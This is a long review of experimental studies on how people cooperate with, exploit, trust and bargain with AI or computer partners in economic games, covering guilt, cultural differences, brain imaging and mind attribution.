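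The participants who expected their partner to go ahead are more relevant to threats. Of these, 21 of 34 (62%) yielded to a human and 16 of 30 (53%) yielded to an AI, but with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance. Refusing to yield wasn't necessarily reckless, because a participant who was only 55% sure that the partner would go ahead would still earn slightly more on average by going ahead too (45 points against 42.5). The experiment gives no clear evidence that people who expect their partner to go ahead are less likely to yield to a machine than to a human.

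The result in the chicken game was also less stable than the one in the trust game. Karpus and colleagues repeated the chicken game in 2020 with 214 people, all facing an AI, and more of them yielded than in 2019. The researchers attribute this partly to people exploiting the AI less and partly to people becoming more cautious and cooperative during the COVID-19 pandemic. The 2020 study had no group facing humans, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

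Nobody in these games could send a message, make a demand or commit to a move in advance. Participants formed their expectations from the word "AI", a short description and the payoffs. A machine that announced it would go ahead might change those expectations, but the chicken experiments can't show by how much.

### Why people feel freer to exploit a machine

People may exploit machines more because they feel less guilty about it. de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016) made this claim in *People Dont Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*, before the experiments by Karpus and colleagues. In *People show envy, not guilt, when making decisions with machines*, de Melo and Gratch (2015) wrote that people still feel envy toward machines. Together, these would mean that people mind having less than a machine but don't mind having more.

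Karpus and colleagues asked participants to rate six emotions from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very) after they learned the result of the game. In the Reciprocity game, first players who took everything felt significantly less guilty if their victim was an AI. In the American trust game and prisoner's dilemma combined, people who had exploited an AI reported an average guilt of 0.7. The average was also low, at 1.5, for people who had exploited a human.

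These averages may understate the difference, because they cover only people who defected. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating a human probably didn't cheat one, and so is missing from the human average, but may have defected against the AI. But participants gave their ratings after choosing, and some may have played down their guilt to justify what they had done. The ratings show a correlation between guilt and exploitation, but not that a lack of guilt causes people to exploit.

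People may also exploit a machine because nobody seems to lose anything. Karpus and colleagues tried to address this in 2020 by sending the AI's money to an institution, and people still exploited the AI in the trust game. This result weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because an institution is easier to ignore than a particular person. Bargaining experiments have tested more directly whether a human beneficiary makes a difference.

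Social norms may also protect machines less. A driver who cuts in front of someone risks an angry look, and Karpus and colleagues point out that a self-driving car can't give one. They also suggest that people cooperate partly because they see cooperation as a compromise in which each side gives up some of its interests. If people think an AI cooperates only because somebody programmed it to, they may see no sacrifice to repay.

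A norm of favouring one's own group could have a similar effect. *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers*, by de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, reports four experiments comparing how people cooperate with humans and computers. In the first, people gave more money to a human than to a computer, which the researchers attribute to how people sort others into social groups. Karpus and colleagues doubt that machines are an ordinary out-group. People usually cooperate less with outsiders because they expect less cooperation from them, but Karpus's participants did not expect less from machines. The two accounts may still be compatible, since a person could care less about outsiders while trusting them just as much.

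### Japan and the United States

If people everywhere cared nothing for a program's losses, they would exploit AI partners everywhere. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, tested this by running the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan in 2021. They translated the American instructions and compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played the same games in 2019:

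| Cooperation rate | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

Japanese participants who exploited the AI also felt much guiltier about it, reporting an average guilt of 2.5 compared with 0.7 among Americans. The Japanese participants felt about equally guilty whether they had exploited an AI or a human. The AI's earnings benefited nobody in either country, so the lack of a human beneficiary can't explain exploitation by itself. Karpus and colleagues mention evidence that people in Japan are more likely to believe that robots have emotions, but they only speculate that this explains the difference. They also suggest that Japanese participants may have been more likely to imagine a person who would gain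 from the AI's success.

The results don't rule out that people in Japan exploit machines. Second players there cooperated 10 percentage points less with the AI than with humans. The difference wasn't significant, but the researchers calculated that their study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed in the two games combined. There is better evidence that people exploit machines less in Japan than in the United States. The difference between the countries was clear in the trust game but not significant in the prisoner's dilemma.

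The American data were collected before the pandemic and the Japanese data during it. That could explain some of the contrast, if the pandemic made people more cooperative with everyone. But Americans still exploited the AI in the trust game in 2020, so timing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Another comparison of the two countries suggests that a machine's behaviour can matter more than its label. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (2019), participants in the United States and Japan played partners from a different culture who displayed emotions. Participants cooperated 41% of the time with humans and 34% with machines. The partners' expressions made a larger difference. Participants cooperated 45% of the time when the expressions signalled cooperation and 29% when they signalled competition. Participants in the study by Karpus and colleagues saw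 no such expressions, which may have made the label more important in their games.

### When ChatGPT decides for a person

In the experiments described so far, programs played for themselves or for an institution. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT made decisions for one of two human players, and that player still received the resulting money. The 3,552 participants played five kinds of game online, including the trust game, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Fairness, trust, trustworthiness, cooperation and coordination all fell when ChatGPT took over the partner's decision. An earlier version of the paper came out in January 2024, so the results concern early versions of ChatGPT.

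A real person lost money when participants refused to cooperate, so participants couldn't excuse their refusal by saying nobody was on the other side. The explanation also seems to differ from the one in the American experiments. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports that participants expected ChatGPT to be more selfish and less fair than a human, but it tended to make generous choices that increased the total payout. The coordination game was the exception, because ChatGPT rarely picked the option most people would choose.

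The contrast is clearest in the stag hunt, where players earn less by defecting against a cooperating partner than by cooperating, so they have little reason to exploit a partner they trust. Karpus and colleagues found no significant drop in cooperation with their AI in this game. Participants in the ChatGPT experiment, however, chose the safe option more often to protect themselves, because they assumed that ChatGPT wouldn't cooperate.

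The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Karpus and colleagues described an unnamed AI, usually one that was learning to respond to outcomes as people do. Dvorak and colleagues used a commercial product that people already had opinions about. It also acted on behalf of somebody else, so participants may have expected it to look after that person's interests at their expense. Players in the first study were American, while most in the second were people in the United Kingdom. Neither study varied all of these features separately, so it is unclear which made people suspicious.

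Dvorak and colleagues also let players hand their decisions to ChatGPT, and varied whether the partner would find out or knew only that it might have happened. According to Petrova, people who were uncertain behaved as they did with ordinary human partners. Players delegated about 40% of the time, and were more likely to do so when their partner wouldn't know.

People may give a possible human the benefit of the doubt because they don't want to mistreat a person by mistake. A simpler explanation is that uncertainty weakens their reaction. If a participant thinks there is a 40% chance that ChatGPT made the decision, her distrust should have a smaller effect than when she is sure, and a smaller effect is harder to detect. Either way, experiments that tell participants a machine is involved may overstate how strongly people react to machines online, where they often can't tell whether they are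 dealing with one.

Earlier studies of repeated games found something similar. Karpus and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Crandall and colleagues showed that algorithms could get people to cooperate as long as people thought they were playing a human. In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that cooperation collapsed once people knew their partner was a machine.

### One machine among several people

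People have less opportunity to single out a machine in a group. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put 236 online participants into groups of three humans and one program. The program was labeled on screen as a human in some groups and as an AI in others. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and could put any number of them into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four.

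The label made almost no difference to contributions. Under both labels, the average started at around 40 to 50 tokens and fell to 30 to 40. The estimated difference between the labels was 0.4 tokens, and a further test ruled out an effect larger than 5 tokens in either direction. Participants' contributions depended more on what they and the rest of the group had given in the previous round.

Participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the program had done. It always gave all 100 tokens in some groups, always gave nothing in others, and copied the group's previous average in the rest, but this made little difference to what people contributed. Since they hardly responded to how much the program gave, it isn't surprising that they didn't respond to its label either. The result therefore doesn't show that people judge machines by their behaviour and ignore the label.

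The game also gave participants no way to exploit only the AI. Each token in the pot returned 0.375 tokens to every player, so a participant who kept a token withheld as much from each of the two other humans as from the AI. Guilt about cheating people could therefore keep contributions up in both conditions. In the trust game, a second player who defects against an AI reduces only the AI's payoff.

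Mutzner and colleagues also measured norms by asking participants how acceptable it was to contribute different amounts, and ratings were similar in both conditions. However, the questions were about contributions in general and didn't ask whether it was acceptable to cheat an AI, so the ratings can't settle whether weaker norms explain exploitation.

In an experiment by Makovi and colleagues (2025), which Mutzner and colleagues discuss, participants who believed that all their partners were machines cooperated less than people who believed they were with humans. Letting players punish each other raised cooperation with the machines but didn't close the gap. Letting them both punish and reward each other did. Norms may therefore need more enforcement when the other players are machines. But punishment and rewards also change which choice earns the most, so they could make a selfish player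 cooperate without changing how she feels about machines.

Even with a single partner, the AI label doesn't always reduce cooperation. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi et al., 2025), 402 participants played a prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI and given different genders. Mutzner and colleagues report no significant difference in overall cooperation with human and AI partners. The original gap in this game was only 13 percentage points, so it isn't surprising that some experiments miss it.

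### What people learn from repeated games

In most of the single-partner experiments above, each pair played only once. With experience, people could exploit machines less if they learned that a machine was trustworthy, or more if they learned they could defect without being punished.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma from Blonski and colleagues shows that the gap can grow. Participants played ten separate games against a series of humans, the human-copying imitator or the profit-seeking optimizer. These are the rates at which they cooperated in the opening round, leaving out the first three games:

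| Chance of another round | Against humans | Against the imitator | Against the optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| 55% | 53% | 30% | 8% |
| 85% | 77% | 65% | 57% |

In the first game, more than half of participants opened by cooperating, whichever kind of opponent they faced. Cooperation then fell faster against the algorithms than against humans, although the difference in trend between humans and the imitator was only borderline significant (p = 0.06). Much of the decline against the optimizer was sensible, because when the chance of another round was 40% or 55%, it always opened by defecting and cooperating with it would have lost money.

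When the chance was 85%, the optimizer always opened by cooperating. Humans in the same condition did so only about three quarters of the time, yet participants cooperated more with them. Participants averaged 87 points a round against the optimizer, which averaged 56. Each would have averaged 90 if both had cooperated throughout, so participants earned no more on average than they would have from steady cooperation, and the machine earned much less.

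Blonski and colleagues didn't report what participants expected the algorithm to do in each round, so although this looks like exploitation, some participants may have defected because they didn't trust an opponent they knew was trying to maximise its own earnings. The experiment is therefore less informative about exploitation than the one-shot trust game, where the second player already knows that the machine has cooperated.

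In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) let people choose between human partners and bots that ran on an LLM. The bots were more trustworthy than the humans, but people didn't favour them when their identity was hidden, because they credited humans with the bots' good behaviour. Once people knew which partners were machines, they could learn from experience to prefer the bots. A label that reduces cooperation in a single encounter can therefore help a trustworthy machine over time, because it lets people attribute the good behaviour to the machine. The participants who met ChatGPT in one-off games had no chance to learn that it was generous.

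People may come to prefer an AI partner because it is dependable, and still exploit it for the same reason. A person who picks a reliable bot benefits from its reliability, just as the first player in the trust game benefits when the second player cooperates. Americans in the first player's role were already as willing to trust an AI as a human in 2019. They treated the AI worse only as second players, when it had already trusted them and they could earn more by not cooperating.

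## How much intention people read into a machine's choices

The Americans who failed to return an AI's cooperation may have thought that it never meant to do them a favour. The ultimatum game lets experimenters study the opposite case, where a machine's choice leaves someone worse off. A recipient might refuse a low offer to punish the proposer for being mean, which makes sense only if someone meant the offer. She might also refuse because she dislikes ending up with less than the other player, in which case it doesn't matter who chose the split, or whether anyone did.

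### Low offers that nobody chose

*When social outcomes aren't fair* (Blount, 1995) compared offers from a person who would keep the rest of the money with offers from a neutral party and from a random device. People accepted unequal splits more often when a computer drew them at random than when another participant chose them. *Double Standards* (Croson and Konow, 2007) explains the logic of this comparison with an offer of $3 out of $10. A recipient who cares only about how the money is divided should treat the $3 the same way whether it came from a proposer or from chance. A recipient who refuses it from a proposer but accepts it from a random draw is reacting to unkindness.

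Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, varied what else the proposer could have offered. An offer of $2 out of $10 looks greedy if the only other option was an even split, but almost generous if the only other option was to offer nothing, even though the recipient gets $2 either way. People refused the same unequal offer more often when the proposer could have made a more equal one, so they were responding partly to the proposer's choice and not only to the money.

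This suggests one reason a program's low offer might cause less anger. If a recipient thinks the program was written to offer $2 and could not have offered anything else, she is in much the same position as someone whose human proposer had nothing better to offer.

Blount's random device, though, divided money between two people rather than acting as an opponent itself, so anyone who refused an offer took money away from a person who had done nothing wrong. That gives people a reason to accept a low offer regardless of what they think of machines.

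### When the computer is the proposer

In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues (2003) introduced each of their 19 participants to ten people. Each participant then lay in a brain scanner and accepted or rejected 20 offers for splitting $10, ten presented as coming from those people and ten as coming from a computer. A photograph of the person or a picture of a computer appeared before each offer. A script produced both sets of offers, which were identical.

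Nobody refused an even split. These are the refusals of the lowest offers, with each participant answering two of each type:

| Offer | Refused from a person | Refused from a computer |
|---|---|---|
| $2 of $10 | 47% (18 of 38) | 16% (6 of 38) |
| $1 of $10 | 61% (23 of 38) | 34% (13 of 38) |

The paper shows the computer's refusal rates only in a graph, so the figures in the right-hand column are calculated from its human refusal rates and test statistics, which match these counts exactly.

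The offers were identical, so the gap comes from whether the proposer was labelled a human or a machine. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported p-values of 0.003 and 0.02 suggest, because the test treats 38 answers from 19 people as if they came from 38 people. Participants had also met the human proposers and seen their faces, which may have made a stingy offer from them feel more personal than one from a stranger.

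It is less obvious why participants turned down about a third of the computer's $1 offers, since there was nobody to punish. Offers from people and from the computer came in random order, so some participants may have set a minimum and applied it to every offer. Others may have minded having less than a machine, which would fit de Melo and Gratch's claim that people still feel envy toward machines.

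### Refusing half the money

In a 2023 experiment, 908 online participants from the Netherlands, Belgium and France each had €16 to share with another participant. The money consisted of four €2 coins and 800 one-cent coins. Every participant received an offer of all 800 cents, which was exactly half of the money but in inconvenient coins, and would leave the €2 coins for the other person. Some believed that the other person had proposed this, and the rest believed that a computer had picked it at random.

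Seventeen percent of participants refused the offer when it seemed to come from a person, compared with 10% when it seemed to come from a computer. Participants also rated the person's offer as slightly less fair, at 4.98 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.31 for the computer's.

The gap of 7 percentage points shows how much it mattered that a person had made the choice. But the 10% who refused the computer's offer couldn't have been punishing anyone. The researchers think some people dislike inequality even when nobody intended it. This makes sense here, because another participant would have received the better coins and refusing took them away. In two earlier experiments by the same researchers, at most 3% of students refused when both sides got the same mix of coins, so 10% is well above what one would expect from carelessness.

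Dislike of inequality may account for less than the full 10%, because some of these participants may just not have wanted 800 coins. Participants had been told that a courier would deliver the cash, and the online experiment had no group in which both sides received equally bad coins. The equal offers in the earlier experiments contained at most 200 small coins.

Neither punishment nor a dislike of inequality can explain some refusals. In the impunity game, the proposer keeps their share even if the recipient refuses, so refusing hurts only the recipient and makes the inequality worse. Yamagishi and colleagues reported in 2009 that about 40% of participants still refused unfair offers in this game. They may have been protesting, or unwilling to accept something they found degrading. Someone who refuses a computer's offer could have the same motives, so a refusal alone is poor evidence that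 she thinks the computer meant to be unfair. The difference between refusal rates for human and computer offers is better evidence.

People who punish a machine for a bad offer won't necessarily reward it for a good one. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* (2012) disputes that people punish unfairness and repay kindness out of a single preference for fairness. Croson and Konow found that people with money at stake punished unkindness but did not reward kindness, even when everyone was human. So the Americans who kept the money after an AI trusted them could still have refused an unfair offer from it.

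### People who refuse machines just as often

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) report in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* that most experiments have found that people accept more unfair offers from machines than from humans. But they also cite a 2013 experiment by Torta and colleagues in which people refused unfair offers from a computer more often than from humans or robots.

Treiman and colleagues found no clear difference between how people answered offers from an AI and offers from a human. In their first experiment, 213 online participants each answered 12 offers of each kind, for $1 to $6 out of $10. One test of the difference came close to significance (p = 0.051), but another did not (p = 0.18). In a second experiment with more than 300 participants, neither test came close.

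This doesn't necessarily mean that participants saw the AI's offers as intentional, because they may have barely reacted to the humans as people. A human proposer appeared on the screen only as an outline of a head, whereas participants in the study by Sanfey and colleagues had met the human proposers. Refusing an unfair offer could also cost at most 15 cents, because the bonus was 5% of the amount in one randomly chosen round.

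Treiman and colleagues mainly wanted to see whether people would give up money to teach an AI to be fair. In the first experiment, they told some participants that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session. These participants refused more unfair offers than those who heard nothing about training. In the second experiment, participants also refused more unfair offers when only other people would meet the AI, and they did so about as often as those who would meet it themselves.

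These participants had a reason to refuse an offer even if they thought the AI meant nothing by it, because they could expect the AI to learn from the refusal. But Treiman and colleagues did not explain how the AI would learn, so participants had to guess what a refusal would teach it. The training groups also saw a picture of a webcam in every round. Some participants may have refused more unfair offers because they felt watched and wanted to look principled.

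Baker, Cabrera and Joy (2014), in *No Fair! Ultimatum Game rejection rates for human-computer interactions*, had people chat online with a partner they believed to be artificial, which always offered them $2 out of $10. In the preliminary data, participants preferred losing the $2 to letting the program "keep" $8, even when the researchers made it very obvious that it was artificial. In their one-paragraph report, the researchers don't give refusal rates or say whether people refused a human partner more often, so the study shows only that people do refuse offers from machines.

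Conversation could still lead people to read more intention into a machine's offer. The programs in the experiments by Sanfey and by Treiman only showed a number, whereas an LLM can justify its offer, apologise for it or insist that it is fair. Each of these gives people more reason to think that the LLM meant what it did.

### How a machine's behaviour affects refusals

A proposer's behavior over several rounds can matter more than whether it is labeled human or computer. In *Compound effects of expectations and actual behaviors in human-agent interaction*, Hayashi and Okada (2017) had 76 Japanese psychology students respond to offers for splitting 1,000 yen. Each student played 15 rounds against a supposed human and 15 against a supposed computer. The proposer was always a program. For some students it made random offers, and for others it used one of three rules to adjust its offers after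 each acceptance or refusal.

When offers were random, the students refused more often if they believed the proposer was human. When the program adapted to them, this belief made no significant difference. Hayashi and Okada conclude that people rely on an opponent's behaviour when they can make sense of it, and otherwise on what they have been told about the opponent.

When the program adapted, the students had another reason to ignore the label, because refusing could change the next offer. Under the simplest rule, the program repeated an offer if the student accepted it and switched to one that favoured the other side if the student refused. Refusing a bad offer was therefore a sensible way to bargain for a better one, whether or not the proposer had a mind. Students had no such reason to refuse random offers, so those refusals are better evidence of how they felt about the proposer.

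### Brain activity when playing machines

Brain imaging might help resolve these ambiguities. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow, which indicate where the brain is more active. When people think about what others know or want, two areas tend to become more active: the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, and the temporoparietal junction, above and behind the ear. Less activity in these areas when people play a machine may mean they are thinking less about its intentions.

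In *A functional imaging study of cooperation in two-person reciprocal exchange*, McCabe, Houser and colleagues (2001) scanned 12 people while they played trust games against humans and a computer. Seven consistently tried to cooperate with the human, and their prefrontal areas were more active when they played the human than when they played the computer. The other five showed no significant difference.

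But participants knew that the computer followed a fixed strategy with set probabilities, so they had nothing to work out about what it wanted. The result shows that people think differently about an opponent when its behaviour has been explained to them, but it provides little evidence about how they think about a machine whose strategy they don't know. It is also hard to draw conclusions from the group of five, because a real difference could easily go undetected in a group that small.

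Krach, Hegel and colleagues (2008), in *Can Machines Think?*, tested several kinds of machine. They introduced 20 young men to four partners:

- an ordinary computer;
- a robot made of Lego with two arms for pressing buttons;
- a humanoid robot that looked like a five-year-old child from the waist up;
- a man.

Participants played a repeated game in a brain scanner against each of four partners: a computer, a Lego robot, a humanoid robot and a man. All four actually made the same kind of random moves. Activity in the medial frontal cortex and the right temporoparietal junction rose steadily in that order, from the computer to the man.

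Since the partners played alike, the difference must come from what participants believed about them. *Going Beyond the "Synthetic Method"* (2022), a review of research on robots and the brain, draws the same conclusion from this kind of experiment. It also describes a rock-paper-scissors study in which both areas responded less when people believed they were playing a robot.

Still, participants enjoyed the game more and felt more competitive when the partner was more human-like, so they may have paid closer attention without attributing more intentions to the partner. The temporoparietal junction also responds to body movements and to where someone is looking, and it helps people tell their own actions from those of others, so researchers can't tell from a scan alone which of these made it more active. Krach and colleagues acknowledge that they had not checked whether participants saw the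 four partners as increasingly human-like in the order the researchers had assumed.

Krach and colleagues call their game a prisoner's dilemma, but with the payoffs they describe, a player whose partner defected earned 10 points by cooperating and nothing by defecting. In a real prisoner's dilemma, defecting would earn more. This difference makes it hard to compare their participants with people in the experiments on exploitation.

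Other studies have found similar differences. In *Are women better mindreaders?* (2009), medial frontal areas were more active with a human partner than with a computer, and no area associated with thinking about minds was more active with the computer. In *The Prisoner's Dilemma paradigm provides a neurobiological framework for the social decision cascade* (2021), participants cooperated about 46% of the time with partners presented as human and 34% with computers. But Krach and colleagues cite earlier studies that found activity in areas associated with thinking about minds during games against computers too, especially when the computer seemed to respond to the player's decisions.

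Sanfey and colleagues found that the anterior insula, an area linked to anger and disgust, was more active when a low offer came from a person than when it came from a computer. Participants whose insula reacted more strongly to low offers from people also refused more of them. This fits the idea that people found those offers insulting, but the insula also responds to pain, hunger and thirst, and the correlation comes from only 19 people. Brain imaging can show that people react differently to a machine that behaves exactly as a person does, but it can't show that a particular participant thought the machine did something on purpose.

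### Judging machines by results

In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo and colleagues directly asked people to judge scenarios in which either a person or a machine did the same thing. They concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

Most people would excuse a driver who wrecks a parked car while swerving to avoid a child, because she meant well. If a self-driving car did the same, people who judge it by the outcome would give it less credit for its good purpose and focus more on the damage. Judging by outcomes could also shield a machine from some blame. An employer who rejects applicants out of prejudice seems worse than one who rejects them by mistake, but for a program, the distinction may hardly matter.

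This could help explain the ultimatum experiments. If people judge a machine by its outcomes, they won't refuse its low offer to punish an insult, but they may still refuse because they dislike the result. Repeating the experiment by Falk and colleagues with a program as the proposer could test this. If people care only about outcomes, they should refuse its $2 offer equally often whether or not it could have offered $5.

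However, people judging a story have nothing at stake. A player who has just lost money to a machine may be quicker to blame it than someone reading about the loss.

### Why unpredictable machines seem to have minds

People attribute more of a mind to some machines than to others. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) argues that people attribute minds to objects partly because they want to understand and control what happens around them, a desire psychologists call *effectance motivation*. People know a lot about how humans think, so treating a confusing object as if it had beliefs and desires gives them a way to predict it. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* includes an everyday example from Nicholas Epley, one of the researchers. Nobody thinks about a car's mind when it starts, but when it won't start, its owner gets angry at it.

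Some earlier evidence suggests that people read more intention into things they can't control or predict. In one experiment, people who had no control over a set of moving marbles described them in more intentional terms than people who could control them. In another, people rated an unpredictable dog as having more human-like qualities, such as a conscious will, than a predictable one. But the two dogs may also have differed in other ways, such as how attractive they were.

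Waytz and colleagues ran six studies. In the first four, which began with computers, people attributed more mind to something non-human when it seemed unpredictable. In the fifth, people also did so when they had an incentive to predict its behavior accurately, which should make them want to understand it more. Brain scans showed activity similar to that seen when people think about other humans. The sixth study tested the reverse and found that thinking of something as human-like made it seem more predictable and easier to understand.

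The fifth study is especially relevant to games because a player who can win money by guessing an opponent's next move has the same kind of incentive. Competition may therefore make people more likely to see a mind in a machine, even one they would treat as a tool at work. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2011) reports that many studies have found the same link between wanting control and attributing minds to other people and to God.

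It is harder to say whether people really believe machines have the minds they describe. Someone who says her laptop hates her probably doesn't mean it. Waytz and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions range from metaphor to sincere belief, and expect the wish for control to strengthen both. But a person will probably change how she plays only if she at least partly believes that the machine has intentions.

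In Hayashi and Okada's experiment, students refused random offers less often when they knew the offers came from a program than when they believed a human made them. This gives some reason to doubt that unpredictability leads people to punish a program as they would a person, because it didn't cancel out the effect of being told the opponent was a program. Hayashi and Okada didn't measure how much mind the students attributed to the program, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that unpredictable machines seem more intentional.

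Psychologists often divide the mind into *agency*, the ability to plan and act, and *experience*, the ability to feel things such as pain or pleasure. *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust in human–machine interactions* (2024) links perceived agency to trust and perceived experience to altruism. People who think a machine can plan but can't feel might therefore trust it to cooperate but see no reason to be generous to it. That would match how Americans treated the AI in the trust game, where they also reported little guilt about exploiting it.

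The same view would allow people to think that a machine intends to harm them but doesn't care what happens to itself. Waytz and colleagues cite experiments by Morewedge (2009) in which people were more likely to see an intentional agent behind negative or unexpected events. A threat from an erratic machine would be both, so people may be quick to think it means them harm, but they could still doubt that it will carry out the threat.

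## What people offer machines in bargaining, and whether a human beneficiary matters

Someone may make a machine a low offer because she expects it to accept less than a person would, or because she thinks it is owed less. If she only expects it to accept less, she will raise her offer once she learns that it rejects low ones, but if she thinks it is owed less, she may still offer it less than she would offer a person who rejected the same offers.

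### Bargaining with players labelled AI

In the experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, groups of three people in the United States bargained over 12 points for ten rounds. Each cell of an on-screen grid stood for one way of dividing the points. Players made proposals by moving to a cell and couldn't send messages. Any two players who stayed on the same cell for ten seconds settled the round, and the third could join them there or get nothing. The points lost value steadily and were worthless after two minutes. Participants received their earnings from one randomly chosen round, up to £3.06.

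Every player was human, but in groups where some were labelled Human and others AI, those labelled AI did worse:

| | Labelled Human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Rounds in which the player joined the agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings in those rounds | £0.996 | £0.873 |

Players labelled AI earned about 18% less. About 71% of the gap came from getting worse terms in the agreements they joined, and the rest came from joining fewer agreements. In an earlier experiment by Baranski and colleagues that used almost the same game, women earned less than men, but mostly because other players left them out of agreements.

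The label explains the gap, because Godazgar and colleagues assigned positions at random and nobody bargained more timidly because they believed they were playing as the machine. Players labelled AI did worse whichever labels their two opponents had. One weakness is that 3,249 people joined a group but only 2,234 remained in the analysis, and the researchers don't report whether players labelled AI dropped out more often.

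Most of the money that players labelled AI missed out on went to the others in their group. Players labelled Human earned £0.879 a round in mixed groups, compared with £0.805 in groups where everyone was labelled Human.

The gap also appeared when all three players agreed. Once two players have settled on a cell, the third can only accept what it gives her or go without, so her agreement doesn't necessarily show consent to an unequal split. The last player to join received about 2.6 points fewer than the first. Players labelled AI weren't significantly more likely to join last, but they received about half a point less than players labelled Human who joined at the same stage.

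### Expected to accept less, or owed less

Players' first proposals in a round already offered AI opponents about 0.73 points less than Human opponents. Part of this gap came from players favouring the Human when they faced one opponent of each kind. In that case, players labelled Human offered the Human 3.3 points and the AI 2.4. But players also kept more for themselves when both opponents were AIs than when both were Human. Those labelled Human offered 2.5 points each to two AI opponents and 3.0 each to two Human opponents.

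Both explanations predict these offers, because a player who thinks an AI will settle for 2.5 points will choose the same cell as one who thinks it deserves no more than 2.5.

The difference in offers didn't shrink overall over ten rounds with the same partners, and it grew among proposers labelled Human. The players labelled AI were ordinary people, so experience with them might have corrected a mistaken belief that AI players accept less. The persistent difference could therefore mean that beliefs about what an AI would accept were never the main cause. However, the rules gave players little chance to correct such beliefs. Two players can settle without the third, so someone labelled AI who holds out for more may be left out of the agreement, and if she accepts poor terms instead, she confirms what the others expected.

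Godazgar and colleagues also predicted that players would keep more points in two-player agreements with an AI than with a Human. They call this exploitation, although a player could do it without expecting the AI to cooperate. Players did keep slightly more with AI partners, by an estimated 0.18 points, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test (p = 0.089). It would have been significant in the one-sided test the researchers had planned (p = 0.044), but the same comparison in money rather than points would not (p = 0.076). The experiment therefore doesn't support the exploitation hypothesis, although it doesn't rule out a small effect.

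### What a purely selfish bargainer would offer

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) used a game with a definite best offer for a selfish player. In March 2026, 78 students at the University of Osaka each played ten rounds. Of these students, 26 played against other students and 52 played against GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model. For half of those 52, the model's earnings could be paid to another participant.

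Two players divide 100 points in up to three stages. Player 1 makes an offer, and if Player 2 refuses it, Player 2 makes a counteroffer. If Player 1 refuses that, Player 1 makes a final offer, and if Player 2 refuses again, both get nothing. Each point loses value with delay, and it loses value faster for Player 2:

| Value of each point | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stage 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
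| Stage 3 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

*Backward induction* finds the selfish offer by starting at the last stage and working back. This calculation assumes that both players care only about their own points, know this about each other, and accept an offer when refusing would earn them no more.

1. At stage 3, Player 2 gets nothing by refusing, so Player 1 can offer 0 and keep all 100 points. With the delay, these are worth 36.
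2. At stage 2, Player 1 will therefore refuse anything worth less than 36. Player 2 has to offer 60 points (60 × 0.6 = 36) and keeps 40, which are worth 16.
3. At stage 1, Player 2 can expect 16 from waiting. Player 1 offers 16 and keeps 84.

Almost nobody offered 16 or less, and the average was more than twice that. These are the results for the opening offers, with 130 offers by people in each group:

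| | Human opponent | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, possible human beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer people made | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits people offered | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

People offered other people about 3.5 points more than they offered the model, and were three times as likely to offer them an even split. Fu and colleagues see this as a sign that people care less about being fair to an AI.

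### Whether the lower offers were unkind or just sensible

The best offer depends on what the opponent will accept, and GPT-5.4 did not behave like the selfish player in the calculation. Fu and colleagues later put every possible offer to the model 100 times each. It almost always refused very low offers, and when it refused, it usually proposed 60 points for the human, which are worth 36 at stage 2. Its acceptance rates make it possible to estimate what each offer would earn, assuming that the human then takes the 60:

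| Offer to GPT-5.4 | Accepted | Human's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30% | 48 |
| 30 | 62% | 57 |
| 34 | 84% | 61 |
| 38 | 98% | 61 |

The paper doesn't report these earnings, but they follow from its figures. A player who cared only about money and knew how the model behaved would have offered in the mid to high 30s. People offered it 38.2 on average, which is close to the most profitable offer, so their offers don't show that they treated it unkindly.

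People may have learned over time to offer the model less than they offered humans. In the first five rounds, the estimated difference between offers to humans and to the model was 3.1 points and not statistically significant. In the last five, it was 4.1 points and significant. But offers fell over time in every group, and Fu and colleagues found no clear evidence that they fell faster against the model. The paper also doesn't show how often people accepted each offer, so we can't tell whether the extra points for human opponents were generous or needed to get a deal.

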